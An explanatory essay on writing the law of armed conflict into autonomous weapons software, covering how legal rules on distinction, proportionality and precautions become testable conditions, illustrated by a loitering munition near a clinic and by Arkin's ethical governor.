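# Building the law of war into weapons: how legal rules become code, how the code is locked, and what it can enforce

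## What it means to build the law of war into a weapon

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its main sources are treaties and custom. The most important treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their two Additional Protocols of 1977. Custom binds even states that never joined a given treaty. Commanders and soldiers must learn these rules and apply them under pressure, and they may face a court if they break them. Some engineers and lawyers want to add a safeguard that does not depend on soldiers' obedience by writing the rules into a weapon's software, so that the software blocks any attack that IHL forbids.

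The proposal has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, the weapon cannot, in any situation, carry out an attack that international humanitarian law forbids, so a single counterexample refutes it. In the weak form, unlawful attacks become rarer. Testing this requires counting violations and comparing the count with a baseline. The choice of baseline matters because the same weapon might commit violations less often than a frightened conscript at a roadblock but more often than an officer with live video and ten minutes to think.

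A weapon that never fires completely satisfies the strong form, which makes violations "impossible", so a serious version must also require the weapon to attack enough lawful targets for an army to want it. "Impossible" can also mean two things, and it is easy to mistake a proof of the first for a proof of the second. The first is that the weapon cannot violate the conditions in its own code, which is a property of the software that engineers can try to prove. The second is that the weapon cannot violate the law, which also requires that the conditions match the law and that the sensors give a true picture of the world.

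### The three duties in attack

The most important rules here are in Additional Protocol I. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so a defensive strike is also an attack. Anyone who attacks has three duties, which are also part of customary law.

Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) means aiming only at military objectives. Civilians are off limits unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and then only while they do so. Article 41 also protects soldiers who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered or because wounds or sickness have left them defenceless. For objects, Article 52(2) sets a two-part test: the object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military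 advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first part by its nature, while a hotel where troops are sleeping meets it by its use, but only until they leave. If there is doubt about a person, or about an object that normally serves civilians, the protocol requires attackers to presume civilian status.

Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both are judged as of the moment of decision, so civilian deaths do not by themselves make an attack unlawful, and an attack can be unlawful even if by luck no civilians die.

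Precautions (Article 57) are duties of care. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

Lawyers disagree about when an attacker can complete these duties if the weapon picks its own target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, holds that the legal assessment must come before activation, because no person intervenes afterwards. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, requires the user to foresee every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and the whole period, and be satisfied that each would be lawful. Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify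 into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object in law and confirming that this particular object is the one to attack. He concludes that nobody can complete verification at activation. *Target Selection by Machines*, a shorter piece by Sari for the Lieber Institute, gives the example of a user who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives but must still establish whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

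This disagreement about timing affects the legal role of a check that a weapon with built-in legal rules makes in flight. If the ICRC is right, the check is an extra safeguard on top of a judgement that a person has already made, but if Sari is right, it is part of how the attacker verifies the target, and a bad check means that nobody performed the duty to verify.

### Autonomous weapons and legal review

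An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the ICRC, the weapon's sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflection, and its software compares the measurements with a stored target profile. A match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon may not know what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

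A weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence to fit the definition. Mines fit it, and so do the automatic guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely does not fit, and neither does a missile that flies itself to a target a person has picked. The US Defense Department uses nearly the same definition and includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

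Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that this standard view is far too broad, since read literally it includes a trained combat dog. They object more strongly to a narrower definition that requires the weapon to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. They argue that a weapon that rewrites itself in the field could not pass the tests the law requires, so including learning in the definition would make autonomous weapons unlawful by definition. That seems right, and it is a reason to treat learning as an optional design feature of autonomous weapons.

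In 2026 a group of government experts, meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports, however, that the November review conference gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the group's chair read the text as covering systems based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. On this reading, a weapon falls outside the characterisation if people have themselves determined the specific group of targets, such as a particular formation that they have identified. It falls inside if they name only a class of targets and the system picks among its members.

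Legal review is a state's examination of whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to determine, when they develop or acquire a weapon, whether its use would "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the result. States outside the protocol, including the United States and Türkiye, are not bound by Article 36. According to the same United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the expert group that it would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations.

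Legal review ordinarily covers the weapon itself, while the three duties apply to each attack. A rifle passes review even though a soldier can murder with it, because the law leaves the choice of target to the soldier. When a weapon's software makes part of that choice, reviewing the weapon becomes hard to separate from judging its attacks. The reviewer has to examine the legally critical code, the part of the software on which compliance with IHL depends, and judge how it will behave in future attacks.

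### Advising, applying and ruling out

Software can relate to a rule in different ways, as a car and a speed limit show. The dashboard may beep when the driver goes too fast, in which case the software only warns and the driver decides what to do. The car may instead read the road signs and brake by itself, so that the software applies the rule, correctly or not, each time the limit changes. Or the manufacturer may fit an engine that cannot exceed 90 kilometres an hour. The design then makes the violation impossible, and the driver cannot go faster even if a passenger is dying.

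Armies already use advisory software, such as programs that help an officer choose targets. The ICRC calls these decision support systems and distinguishes them from autonomous weapons because a person still orders the strike. Software that applies a rule tests sensor data against set conditions and releases or withholds the weapon accordingly. A design that rules out violations makes the weapon incapable of the forbidden act. For example, a warhead's arming circuit can be built so that it doesn't work outside a fixed area. This is enforcement by architecture, which the legal theorist Roger Brownsword calls technological management.

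Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar, made this relation famous with the phrase "code is law" in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. He meant that software regulates people's behavior online much as statutes do, because its design determines what they can do.

The strong form of the proposal needs enforcement by architecture. Advice that an officer can ignore, or a check that an operator can switch off, may make violations rarer but cannot make them impossible. The boundary between architecture and the application of a rule is less clear than the car example suggests. A program that tests every proposed strike, and that the operator cannot bypass, is still applying a rule case by case and can get a case wrong. But the operator cannot carry out a strike that fails the test, so it helps to ask whose choice the design has removed.

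The law treats these relations differently. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, drew on state proposals and a workshop with 27 legal experts. They found wide agreement that IHL lets people use autonomous functions to support, inform and even carry out parts of the judgements that the three duties require, and that this reliance has limits, but no agreement on where the limits lie. Participants argued, among other things, that accountability cannot pass to a machine and that some rules call for judgements that nobody can restate as technical indicators. The ICRC is stricter, holding that machines may carry out technical tasks but people must determine whether an attack is lawful.

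This dispute also applies to a disabled arming circuit. The circuit makes no legal judgement and only limits what a person can do, but whoever set its boundary made one, perhaps months earlier, about attacks they would never see.

### The road and the clinic

In an invented example, a brigade expects enemy armour on a twelve-kilometre stretch of road between two and three in the afternoon. An operator launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft carrying a warhead. It circles over an area until it detects a target, then dives into it and explodes. A clinic stands sixty metres from the road. Nobody has to approve the strike after launch. The operator can call it off by radio, but hills and jamming sometimes cut the link.

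The munition senses:

- its own position, from satellite signals with a motion sensor as backup, and the time
- the shape, size and movement of vehicles, through a daylight camera
- heat, through an infrared camera
- whether the radio link is working

It also carries a map of the road, the clinic and the limits of the search area. It cannot sense who is inside a vehicle, what the crew intends, or how much the loss of one carrier would matter to the battle.

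It may attack enemy tanks and armoured personnel carriers of the types in its target profile, on that road and within that hour. It must not attack:

- the clinic, its staff or its patients
- ambulances, including an armoured carrier that bears a red cross and is moving the wounded
- the cars, buses and lorries of civilians
- soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have left them defenceless
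- a tank or carrier, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, as it might be for a tank parked against the clinic wall

The entries draw on different duties. The entry on the bus applies the rule of distinction. Attacking the tank at the clinic wall satisfies distinction but may violate proportionality. If a bus pulls alongside a tank while the munition is diving, the duty to cancel or suspend the attack applies. IHL may well permit an attack on a civilian lorry for as long as it carries enemy soldiers, but the brigade has left lorries out of the profile because from the air they look like the lorries in which families flee. That limit is stricter than the law and is part of the rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when it may use force.

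The operator can also break the law before the munition detects anything. The ICRC reads the ban on indiscriminate attacks as making it unlawful to activate a weapon against a type of military vehicle, such as a troop carrier, when one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. The legality of the launch, as well as of the strike, therefore depends partly on how well the munition's software recognizes vehicles. The ICRC also wants a new treaty to confine autonomous weapons to situations in which no civilians or civilian objects are present. A built-in legal limit would matter most in missions like this one, which current law may allow but such a treaty would forbid.

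Fitting such a limit to this munition takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before. Engineers start from a rule, such as the protection that IHL gives to medical units, and restate it as a condition that a program can test, such as no strike within a set distance of the clinic's coordinates. A filter then checks each proposed strike against the condition and blocks those that fail. The best-known design for such a filter is the ethical governor of the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. A lock prevents the condition from being changed, either by a learning component, whose behaviour comes from training on data and may change with more of it, or by anyone who might want to edit it. Someone then has to guarantee, by proof or by testing, that the filter and lock will hold in the situations the munition will meet. The last step is to settle who controls the lock, including who sets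 the distance around the clinic and who has the authority to reduce it.

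## Turning the rules of attack into conditions a machine can test

Translating a legal rule into code means restating it as conditions that a program can test. This takes five steps: choosing the rule, breaking it into elements, replacing each element with something measurable, setting thresholds, and deciding what the program does when data are missing. People still judge the result by the legal rule itself. Even for the clinic beside the road, which is one of the easier cases, each step involves a decision that the treaty leaves open.

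### From a clinic to a distance in metres

Choosing the rule also means choosing which version of it to use. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on medical units. A state that is not party to the protocol would start from the Geneva Conventions and customary law instead, and the brigade's rules of engagement may add a stricter limit.

The rule then has at least three elements: whether the building is a medical unit, whether the proposed strike would be an attack on it, and whether it has lost its protection. A strike aimed at a tank on the road outside is not an attack on the clinic, even if fragments break its windows. The rules on proportionality and precautions cover that harm, and they need their own conditions. A clinic loses protection if people use it for acts harmful to the enemy, such as firing from the roof, and normally only after they have ignored a warning.

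The munition cannot sense any of these elements, but it can measure its own position and it carries a map. So the engineers replace "medical unit" with stored coordinates, and "attack on it" with the distance between those coordinates and the aim point. They may drop the question of lost protection and treat the clinic as off limits whatever happens there, which is stricter than the law and much easier to code. Each replacement is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the rule is about. Proxies can fail in both directions. The map still includes an abandoned clinic and omits a tent hospital that opened this morning. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024) treats the data behind a targeting system as a place where developers can build in compliance with IHL long before anyone deploys the system.

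The next step is to choose a threshold, here the no-strike distance around the clinic. Suppose the road runs straight past, 60 metres from the clinic at its closest point. A no-strike distance of 50 metres rules out strikes on none of the road, 100 metres rules them out on a 160-metre stretch, and 200 metres on a stretch of about 380 metres. The treaty gives no distance, so whoever picks one has to consider how far the warhead throws fragments, how accurately the munition dives, and how many lawful targets the brigade is willing to let pass.

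Finally, the engineers decide what happens when data are missing. If jamming makes the munition's position uncertain by thirty metres, the program could call off the strike, widen the 100-metre limit to 130, which closes about 230 metres of road, or carry on from the last good position. Missing data are harder to notice when the program counts civilians. A camera blinded by smoke detects nobody, and a program that records this as zero people will rate the street with the least data as the emptiest. The protocol's presumption of civilian status in case of doubt favours calling off the strike, but the program still needs a figure for how much uncertainty counts as doubt.

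### Which rules translate well

The table runs from the rules that survive this procedure best to those that survive it worst.

| Rule | A condition a program could test | What people must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the area and hour set by the orders | Position and clock fall within stored limits | Very little, once the orders exist |
| Do not attack a listed hospital or monument | The aim point lies beyond a set distance from stored coordinates | The distance, and how old the list may be |
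| Attack only military objectives (an object that is military by nature) | A classifier's score for "tank" exceeds a cutoff | The cutoff, and whether destroying this tank still offers an advantage |
| Spare soldiers who have surrendered or are defenceless | Raised hands, a white flag, a body that does not move | Which signs are enough, and what to do about a sign that nobody listed |
| Civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities | A visible weapon, digging beside a road, movement with fighters | What the person is doing, why, and when it ends |
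| Take feasible precautions | A checklist of sensors used and alternatives compared | What was practicable with these means and this much time |
| Do not cause excessive civilian harm | Expected harm divided by advantage stays below a ratio | How to score harm and advantage, and what the ratio should be |

Lists and boundaries translate well into code because a person has already made the legal judgement. Once someone has classified a building as a hospital, for example, the program only has to measure the distance to it. Recognising a tank is harder, but the question has a factual answer, so testers can count the errors. Whether someone is directly participating in hostilities depends on both what they are doing and why. A man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain, which can look the same from three hundred metres up. Whether a precaution was "feasible" depends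 on what else the attacker could have done, and deciding whether harm is "excessive" means comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit.

In *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, Alan Schuller (2019), a US Marine Corps lieutenant colonel, sorts the rules by whether people can state them as numerical goals. He argues that software will need goals of this kind for at least the foreseeable future. An order not to kill more than five civilians is such a goal, setting aside whether the machine can tell who is a civilian. An order to do the right thing cannot be stated this way because it concerns a quality, for which engineers can only supply numerical proxies.

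Schuller's favourable case is an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines. Its software combines intercepted signals, acoustic signature and movement into a percentage of certainty that a contact is an enemy submarine, and the unmanned submarine attacks if that percentage is above a cutoff that people have set. Fixed rules can still stop the attack, for example if the target is in a harbour or close to an unidentified vessel. The case is easy largely because few civilians operate at that depth. In a crowded city, the same method would need to distinguish a fighter from the person standing next to him, which he thought was beyond the technology of the time.

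His unfavourable case is the ban on causing enemy soldiers unnecessary suffering. He imagines a robot with a laser that learns which shots most effectively make an enemy surrender. It might learn to hit the weapons in soldiers' hands, or it might learn to wound one man so that his screams persuade the others. The designers would have to forbid each cruel method in advance, because the robot lacks the decency that keeps most soldiers from considering such methods. Alternatively, they could restrict it to killing instantly or waiting. That rule would be simple to check, but the robot would lose the adaptability it was built for.

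Schuller wrote before language models could take complex instructions in ordinary words. An operator can now ask a model whether the expected harm is excessive without supplying a number, and the answer may be sensible. But a weapon either strikes or doesn't, so the model's behaviour still implies a threshold, and nobody has written that threshold down where a legal reviewer could read it.

### Proportionality in numbers

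Schuller does not think a numerical standard for "excessive" is impossible. Most military leaders would agree that nobody may bomb an orphanage to kill one soldier on its roof, and that an army would lose if it refused every attack that might kill even one civilian. They disagree about the cases in between. In the past nobody had to settle these disagreements, because commanders decided each case themselves and others rarely second-guessed them, but a program needs the answer beforehand.

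Suppose that a tank has stopped just outside the no-strike distance around the clinic. (All the numbers here are invented.) The software estimates a one-in-five chance that fragments will kill three people waiting in the yard, which gives 0.6 expected civilian deaths. The brigade has assigned the tank a value of 3 on its scale of military advantage. The program permits a strike if

expected deaths ≤ permitted ratio × target value.

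If the permitted ratio is 0.1, the limit is 0.3 deaths and the program forbids the strike. If the ratio is 0.3, the limit is 0.9 and the program allows it. Better cameras and blast models can improve the estimate of 0.6 deaths, but no sensor can measure what the ratio should be. The treaty uses the word "excessive" without giving a number, so whoever chose the ratio before the mission made the legal judgement.

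The target value matters just as much. If an officer raises it from 3 to 9, the limit under the strict ratio rises to 0.9 and the strike goes ahead, with the ratio unchanged. The right value also changes during the battle, since a tank leading an assault matters more than the same tank an hour later with no fuel. The munition cannot detect this change, so it uses the value it carried at launch unless the radio link holds and someone sends a new one.

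An expected number of deaths also doesn't show how the possible harm is distributed. A 60 per cent chance of one death and a 1 per cent chance of sixty deaths both come to 0.6 expected deaths, yet a commander might accept one and refuse the other. To distinguish them, engineers would have to add another condition, such as a ceiling on the worst plausible outcome. The law also counts injuries and damage to civilian objects, so someone must either convert damage such as a wrecked hospital generator into an equivalent number of deaths or leave it out.

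A defender of the method can answer that the program doesn't need the one correct ratio, because the law judges commanders by what a reasonable attacker would have decided, and reasonable attackers differ. Engineers could choose a ratio so strict that no reasonable lawyer would call a permitted strike excessive, and accept that the weapon will not attack some lawful targets. This is a good answer about the ratio, but it depends on the scores for harm and advantage being reasonable in every case the weapon meets. If the software has overlooked a bus, for example, the harm score will be too low, and a strict ratio does not help much.

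### A formal model of a lawful weapon

The most complete attempt to write the whole decision as formulas is a Dutch paper, *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023). It starts from NATO's targeting procedure, the steps by which staff choose a target and a weapon and check both. It identifies the legal test at each step and gives each test its own module with defined inputs and outputs, so that a commander can delegate all the tests or only one of them.

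The model has two parts. The cognitive part, which may use machine learning, prepares the data. It generates a set of options, each combining a target, a weapon, ammunition and a means of delivery, and removes those that target protected people or objects. It then predicts the possible results of each remaining option and their probabilities. It scores each result for military advantage and for civilian welfare, and multiplies each score by the result's probability. Adding these products across all the results gives the option's expected score.

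The reasoning part applies explicit rules, because people must be able to check afterwards why the system chose as it did. It puts every option through five tests:

- **Choice of target.** Article 57(3) of the protocol requires an attacker who can choose between targets of similar military advantage to take the one that endangers civilians least.
- **Proportionality.** Civilian harm must not be too high for the advantage, and a coefficient *p* sets the limit.
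- **Minimisation.** The option must have the best available ratio of advantage to harm.
- **Goals.** The option must achieve at least what the commander asked for.
- **Treaties.** The option must not use a forbidden weapon, or a restricted one in forbidden circumstances.

An option has to meet all five conditions. If several do, the system ranks them by military advantage, and if none does, there is no attack. The system can repeat the whole calculation whenever new information arrives.

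Small decisions in the formulas have legal effects. The cognitive part discards results whose probability is below a threshold for a "reasonable chance". A 2 per cent threshold would exclude the 1 per cent chance of sixty deaths in the example above, reducing the expected toll from 0.6 to zero. The legal rule on choosing between targets applies when their military advantage is similar, but the formula requires equal scores, so it would not apply the rule to targets scoring 3.01 and 3.00. As printed, the proportionality formula makes an option harder to approve when its military advantage is greater. This reverses the test described in the text and is presumably a notation error. A reviewer of legally critical code would have to catch the same error in a weapon.

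The tests can also combine to rule out every option. Suppose one strike offers an advantage of 1 with 0.1 expected civilian deaths, and another offers 3 with 0.6. The commander requires an advantage of at least 2, and the permitted ratio of harm to advantage is 0.3. The smaller strike fails the commander's test. The larger strike is proportionate, but it fails the minimisation test because it yields 5 units of advantage per expected death, while the smaller one yields 10. Applied literally, the formulas allow neither strike. If the system applied the commander's requirement first and minimised harm among the remaining options, it would approve the larger strike. IHL obliges attackers to keep civilian harm low, but it does not specify the order in which a program should run its tests.

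Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a working module for distinction, and they note that it is easier to tell military aircraft from civilian ones than to recognise direct participation in hostilities. They also say that the main technical and moral difficulty is scoring harm and advantage, not balancing the scores afterwards. The scores could come from a written formula or from software trained on examples that people have labelled with numbers. Labelling forces people to put a number on each example, but commanders could not say exactly how much worse it is to kill a health worker than a farmer, or to destroy a museum than a hotel with guests inside, and the law does not require them to. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experimental verification of a formal model of this kind. Such a test can show that the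 model applies its rules as intended, but not that the scores are right.

### Rules that depend on other rules

Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, says that a module that tests one rule at a time leaves out much of what people do when they follow the law. His *LAWS and the Law* (2022) describes three difficulties (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems).

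He calls the first of them heterogeneity. Legal rules vary too much to fit a single template. Some are nearly as specific as a line of code, others are so general that they govern countless situations, and some forbid while others permit.

Rules use ordinary words whose meaning shifts between communities, a difficulty called semantic variation. Article 57(4), for example, requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. This rule is strict if the standard of reasonableness is high, but it restrains almost nothing if the standard is low.

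Global reasoning means that a person applies a rule in the light of other rules, past cases and accepted interpretations. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 manual reads this as a ban on assassination and on putting a price on an enemy's head, which nobody could work out from the word alone. Schieman's other example is the red cross, which marks vehicles that nobody may attack. In counter-insurgency campaigns, however, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be collecting the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. A condition that tests for the emblem protects a marked ambulance but not an unmarked van full of wounded people. Deciding whether to fire on the van requires knowing why the emblem exists and what the enemy has been using vans for.

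One could object that none of this matters if the weapon behaves lawfully. A system trained on many lawful decisions might leave ambulances alone without containing any legal rule. Schieman has some sympathy for this objection, but he worries that such a system would learn something close to the rule instead of the rule itself. It might learn to avoid civilians other things being equal, whereas the law forbids targeting them at all, and nobody could tell from its internal workings which rule it had learned. He adds that trained systems cope badly with cases unlike those they trained on. That weakness may shrink as the technology improves, and he concedes that the question is empirical. The worry about which rule a system has learned is harder to dismiss, because both rules produce the same behaviour in every ordinary case.

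### Keeping legal judgement outside the code

In *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, proposes a three-step process that avoids much of the problem because it does not use software to reach a legal conclusion. Lawyers and programmers first identify the law that applies to an operation and the facts that matter under that law. They then build and train an algorithm around those facts. Finally, people interpret the algorithm's prediction in light of the law.

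Deeks's summary for the Lieber Institute, also called *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), uses detention as an example. A military may detain a person who poses an imperative threat to security. An algorithm to support that decision might use the person's known hostile acts, age, past detentions, employment, tribal relationships, communications, and links to armed groups. Programmers train the algorithm on past cases and can set it to display only high-confidence predictions. The algorithm estimates how likely the person is to be a threat, and a military lawyer decides whether the legal test is met and advises the commander.

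Deeks accepts that abstract, context-dependent rules are very hard to put directly into code. She cites tax software, which reliably calculates what a person owes, as an example of encoding that works. She also expects the attempt itself to be useful, because officials would have to agree in advance on which law applies and which facts count, and commanders would have to say more clearly what drives decisions they now make by judgement.

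The process still leaves legal choices inside the algorithm. Programmers who include tribal relationships as a feature have decided that these can count as evidence of a threat, but the lawyer at the end sees only a percentage. The process also assumes that a lawyer is available between the prediction and the action. For the munition on the road, the lawyer's review would have to happen before launch and cover every strike the munition might make, which is the task the ICRC gives to the person who activates the weapon. Deeks recommends keeping lawyers in the process at least until war becomes "hyperwar", meaning combat too fast for them. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they expect combat to become that fast.

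### What happened when people coded a law

Two experiments have tested how people translate legal rules into code. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues chose a seemingly simple rule, the speed limit. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, 52 programmers worked separately on the same data from an hour-long commute, each writing a program to count violations and issue mock tickets. The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

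Faulty data cannot explain the spread, because the programmers had exact figures for both the car's speed and the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) attributes it to the assumptions they had to make, such as whether to enforce the letter of the law or its intent, which tolerates small excesses. Hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control to it. The programmers also had to decide whether a minute of continuous speeding is one offence or one for each reading. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were computer science students at West Point and had two weeks. Some worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. The researchers recommend such specifications and rigorous testing to reduce the variation. When the researchers asked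 the students whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would if she could write in an exception for herself.

A later experiment added law students. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams (25 people) to turn an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that tells users which debts they can escape through bankruptcy. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The researchers chose the extract because it combines clear rules with a vague standard. For example, child support always survives bankruptcy, but a student loan survives unless repaying it would cause "undue hardship", which American courts assess with two different tests.

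Most of the tools, including those from teams with a legal expert, gave incorrect legal advice and applied too harsh a standard. The participants did not notice the errors. Computer scientists tended to treat the text as complete and spent a median of about seven minutes researching the law online, compared with about thirty-one for law students. One pair concluded from the extract that a fraudster could escape his debts by taking out a student loan, although this seemed wrong to them. Burdon and colleagues (2024) likewise distinguish computational, legal and regulatory ways of interpreting instruments that people turn into code.

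These results do not give an error rate for weapons. The participants were mostly students, who had two weeks for the speeding programs and at most five hours for the bankruptcy tool. Escher and colleagues warn against applying their findings to well-funded projects with long schedules and professional standards, and a weapons programme should be such a project. Neither study tested language models. A model could write all 52 speeding programs in minutes, but someone would still have to specify whether a minute of speeding counts as one offence, or accept whichever interpretation the model's code used.

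The need to choose a unit of counting does carry over to IHL. Suppose the brigade sends ten munitions against ten carriers, each with a value of 3, and each strike carries 0.2 expected civilian deaths. Under the strict ratio of 0.1, the limit per strike is 0.3, so a program that tests each strike alone approves all ten. But once nine burning carriers block the road, destroying the tenth may be worth only 1. The limit for that strike is then 0.1, so the strike should fail the test. Whether to judge the advantage of each strike or of the attack as a whole is a legal question. A programmer who writes a loop over ten targets answers it, but may not realize it.

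A defence ministry could also use Shay and colleagues' method as a check before an army fields a weapon. It could give the same rule to several teams, run their programs on the same recorded missions, and refer every disagreement to someone with the authority to decide it. This would expose assumptions that differ between teams, but not a mistake that they all share. Escher and colleagues watched computer scientists read a statute and found that they made the same kinds of mistake.

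## A filter between the decision to fire and the weapon

Once engineers have restated the rules as conditions, some part of the system has to apply them before the weapon fires. Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, put that part between the program that chooses what the robot does and the motors and release mechanisms that carry it out, which is the last point where software can still stop a strike. He named it the ethical governor after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe bounds.

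The governor checks each action proposed by a separate program, the behavioural controller, and allows, changes or blocks it. It does not look for targets itself. Arkin calls the governor a deliberate bottleneck because every lethal action has to pass this second check. Engineers can add a governor to an existing robot and test it separately, even if nobody can explain how the controller arrives at its proposals.

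The US Army Research Office funded the project. Arkin (2009) writes in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* that he hoped for robots that might act more humanely than people do under great stress. One reason for this hope, according to Arkin, Wagner and Duncan in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, is that a robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot and later plead self-defence. They add that nothing guarantees designers will build it that way.

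### The aim in symbols

Arkin models the robot as a system that produces a response to each situation. The table lists his main symbols, slightly simplified, with invented values for the munition on the road. "Unethical" here means contrary to the law of war or the rules of engagement.

| Symbol | Meaning | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| S | A situation | A tank has stopped near the clinic at 14:20 |
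| ρ (rho) | The response that the controller proposes | Dive at the tank |
| P | All the responses the robot can make | Every possible dive, turn or delay |
| P_unethical | The lethal responses in P that are unethical | Diving at the clinic or at an ambulance |
| C_forbidden | The prohibitions in force | No strike within 100 metres of the clinic |
| C_obligate | The orders that require an attack | Attack enemy tanks on this road between two and three |
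| p | The class that the perception software assigns to an object | Tank |
| λ (lambda) | How certain the software is of that class | 0.94 |
| τ (tau) | The lowest certainty the mission accepts for that class | 0.90 |

The aim is that, in every situation S,

ρ ∉ P_unethical for every ρ that the robot carries out,

where ∉ means "is not a member of". If the controller proposes a response that does belong to P_unethical, the governor replaces it with the null response, which means no lethal action. It then notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan, and tells the operator which constraint the strike would have broken.

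This formula states a goal without giving a way to reach it, since nobody can list all the members of P_unethical. What the governor actually tests is closer to this:

permit ρ only if λ ≥ τ, nothing in C_forbidden is true, and something in C_obligate is true.

A strike that passes must then pass a proportionality check. If the constraints omit a rule, or the evidence is wrong, a response can pass all these tests and still belong to P_unethical. A later section covers how far anyone can prevent such failures in the field.

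The governor allows a strike only if at least one obligation is true and no prohibition is true. Suppose the munition finds an enemy rocket launcher on the road. IHL may well allow an attack on it, but the brigade has ordered attacks only on tanks and armoured carriers, so no obligation is true and the governor blocks the dive. Arkin and colleagues require an obligation partly for accountability, so that every strike can be traced to an order that a particular person accepted before the mission. The requirement also means that no attack is optional, because the robot attacks whenever an order requires it and nothing rules it out.

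Each constraint is a record containing a logical condition, a plain-language description, the source of the rule, and a flag that shows whether it is active for this mission. Prohibitions from the law of war are stored in a long-term memory, which can be changed only with two people's permission. Rules for a single mission are stored in a short-term memory. One prohibition in the prototype lists the law of war as its source and applies when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. That is stricter than the treaties, which protect the landmark itself from attack but not every soldier near it.

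### One strike through the governor

Suppose the tank has stopped on the road, 90 metres from the point nearest the clinic. The clinic is 60 metres back from the road, so the tank is about 108 metres from the clinic, just outside the no-strike distance. The controller proposes a dive.

The governor first turns data from the sensors, the mission orders and any outside intelligence it receives into short statements that are either true or false. Here the statements would include "target identified", "target on the road", "time within the permitted hour" and "target within 100 metres of a medical unit", of which only the last is false. The software puts them in a shared store, called a blackboard, and re-evaluates them each time the controller proposes an action.

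A logic interpreter then fetches the active constraints and tests them against the blackboard. The certainty of 0.94 exceeds the threshold of 0.90; if it did not, the munition could circle for a better view. No prohibition applies, and the order to attack tanks on this road is in force. If the crew had climbed out with their hands raised and the software had recognised the gesture, the governor would have reclassified them as protected and asked friendly forces to take them prisoner.

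An obligation must be true before the weapon can fire, so missing evidence for it prevents a strike, but a prohibition stops a strike only when it is true. Suppose mud covers the red cross on an armoured ambulance. The blackboard then has no record of an emblem, so an ordinary logic interpreter counts the prohibition as false, and the system treats the ambulance like any other carrier. Engineers could instead require positive evidence that a carrier has no emblem, but then the weapon could not fire on any carrier covered in mud.

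The proposed dive now goes to the collateral damage estimator, which searches for a way of attacking that does less harm:

1. Take the weapon that is most effective against this target.
2. Go through the release positions from which it would put the target out of action, and discard any that break a prohibition.
3. Estimate the harm from each remaining position and keep the position with the least.
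4. If that harm is acceptable for a target of this importance, release the weapon there. If not, go back to the second step with the next most effective weapon. If no weapons are left, block the attack.

A lookup table sets the acceptable collateral damage for each of five levels of military necessity. It permits none at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. Arkin's group made up these entries for the demonstration, and anyone fielding such a weapon would have to choose their own using the methods in the previous section.

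The munition has only one warhead, but it can vary its approach. Suppose the brigade has put the tank at level 2 and defined "low" damage as fewer than 0.5 expected civilian deaths. Diving straight in gives the earlier estimate of 0.6, which is too high. An approach that puts the tank's hull between the warhead and the people in the yard gives 0.2. The governor permits the second dive, and the lethality permitter, the last component in the chain, passes it to the controls.

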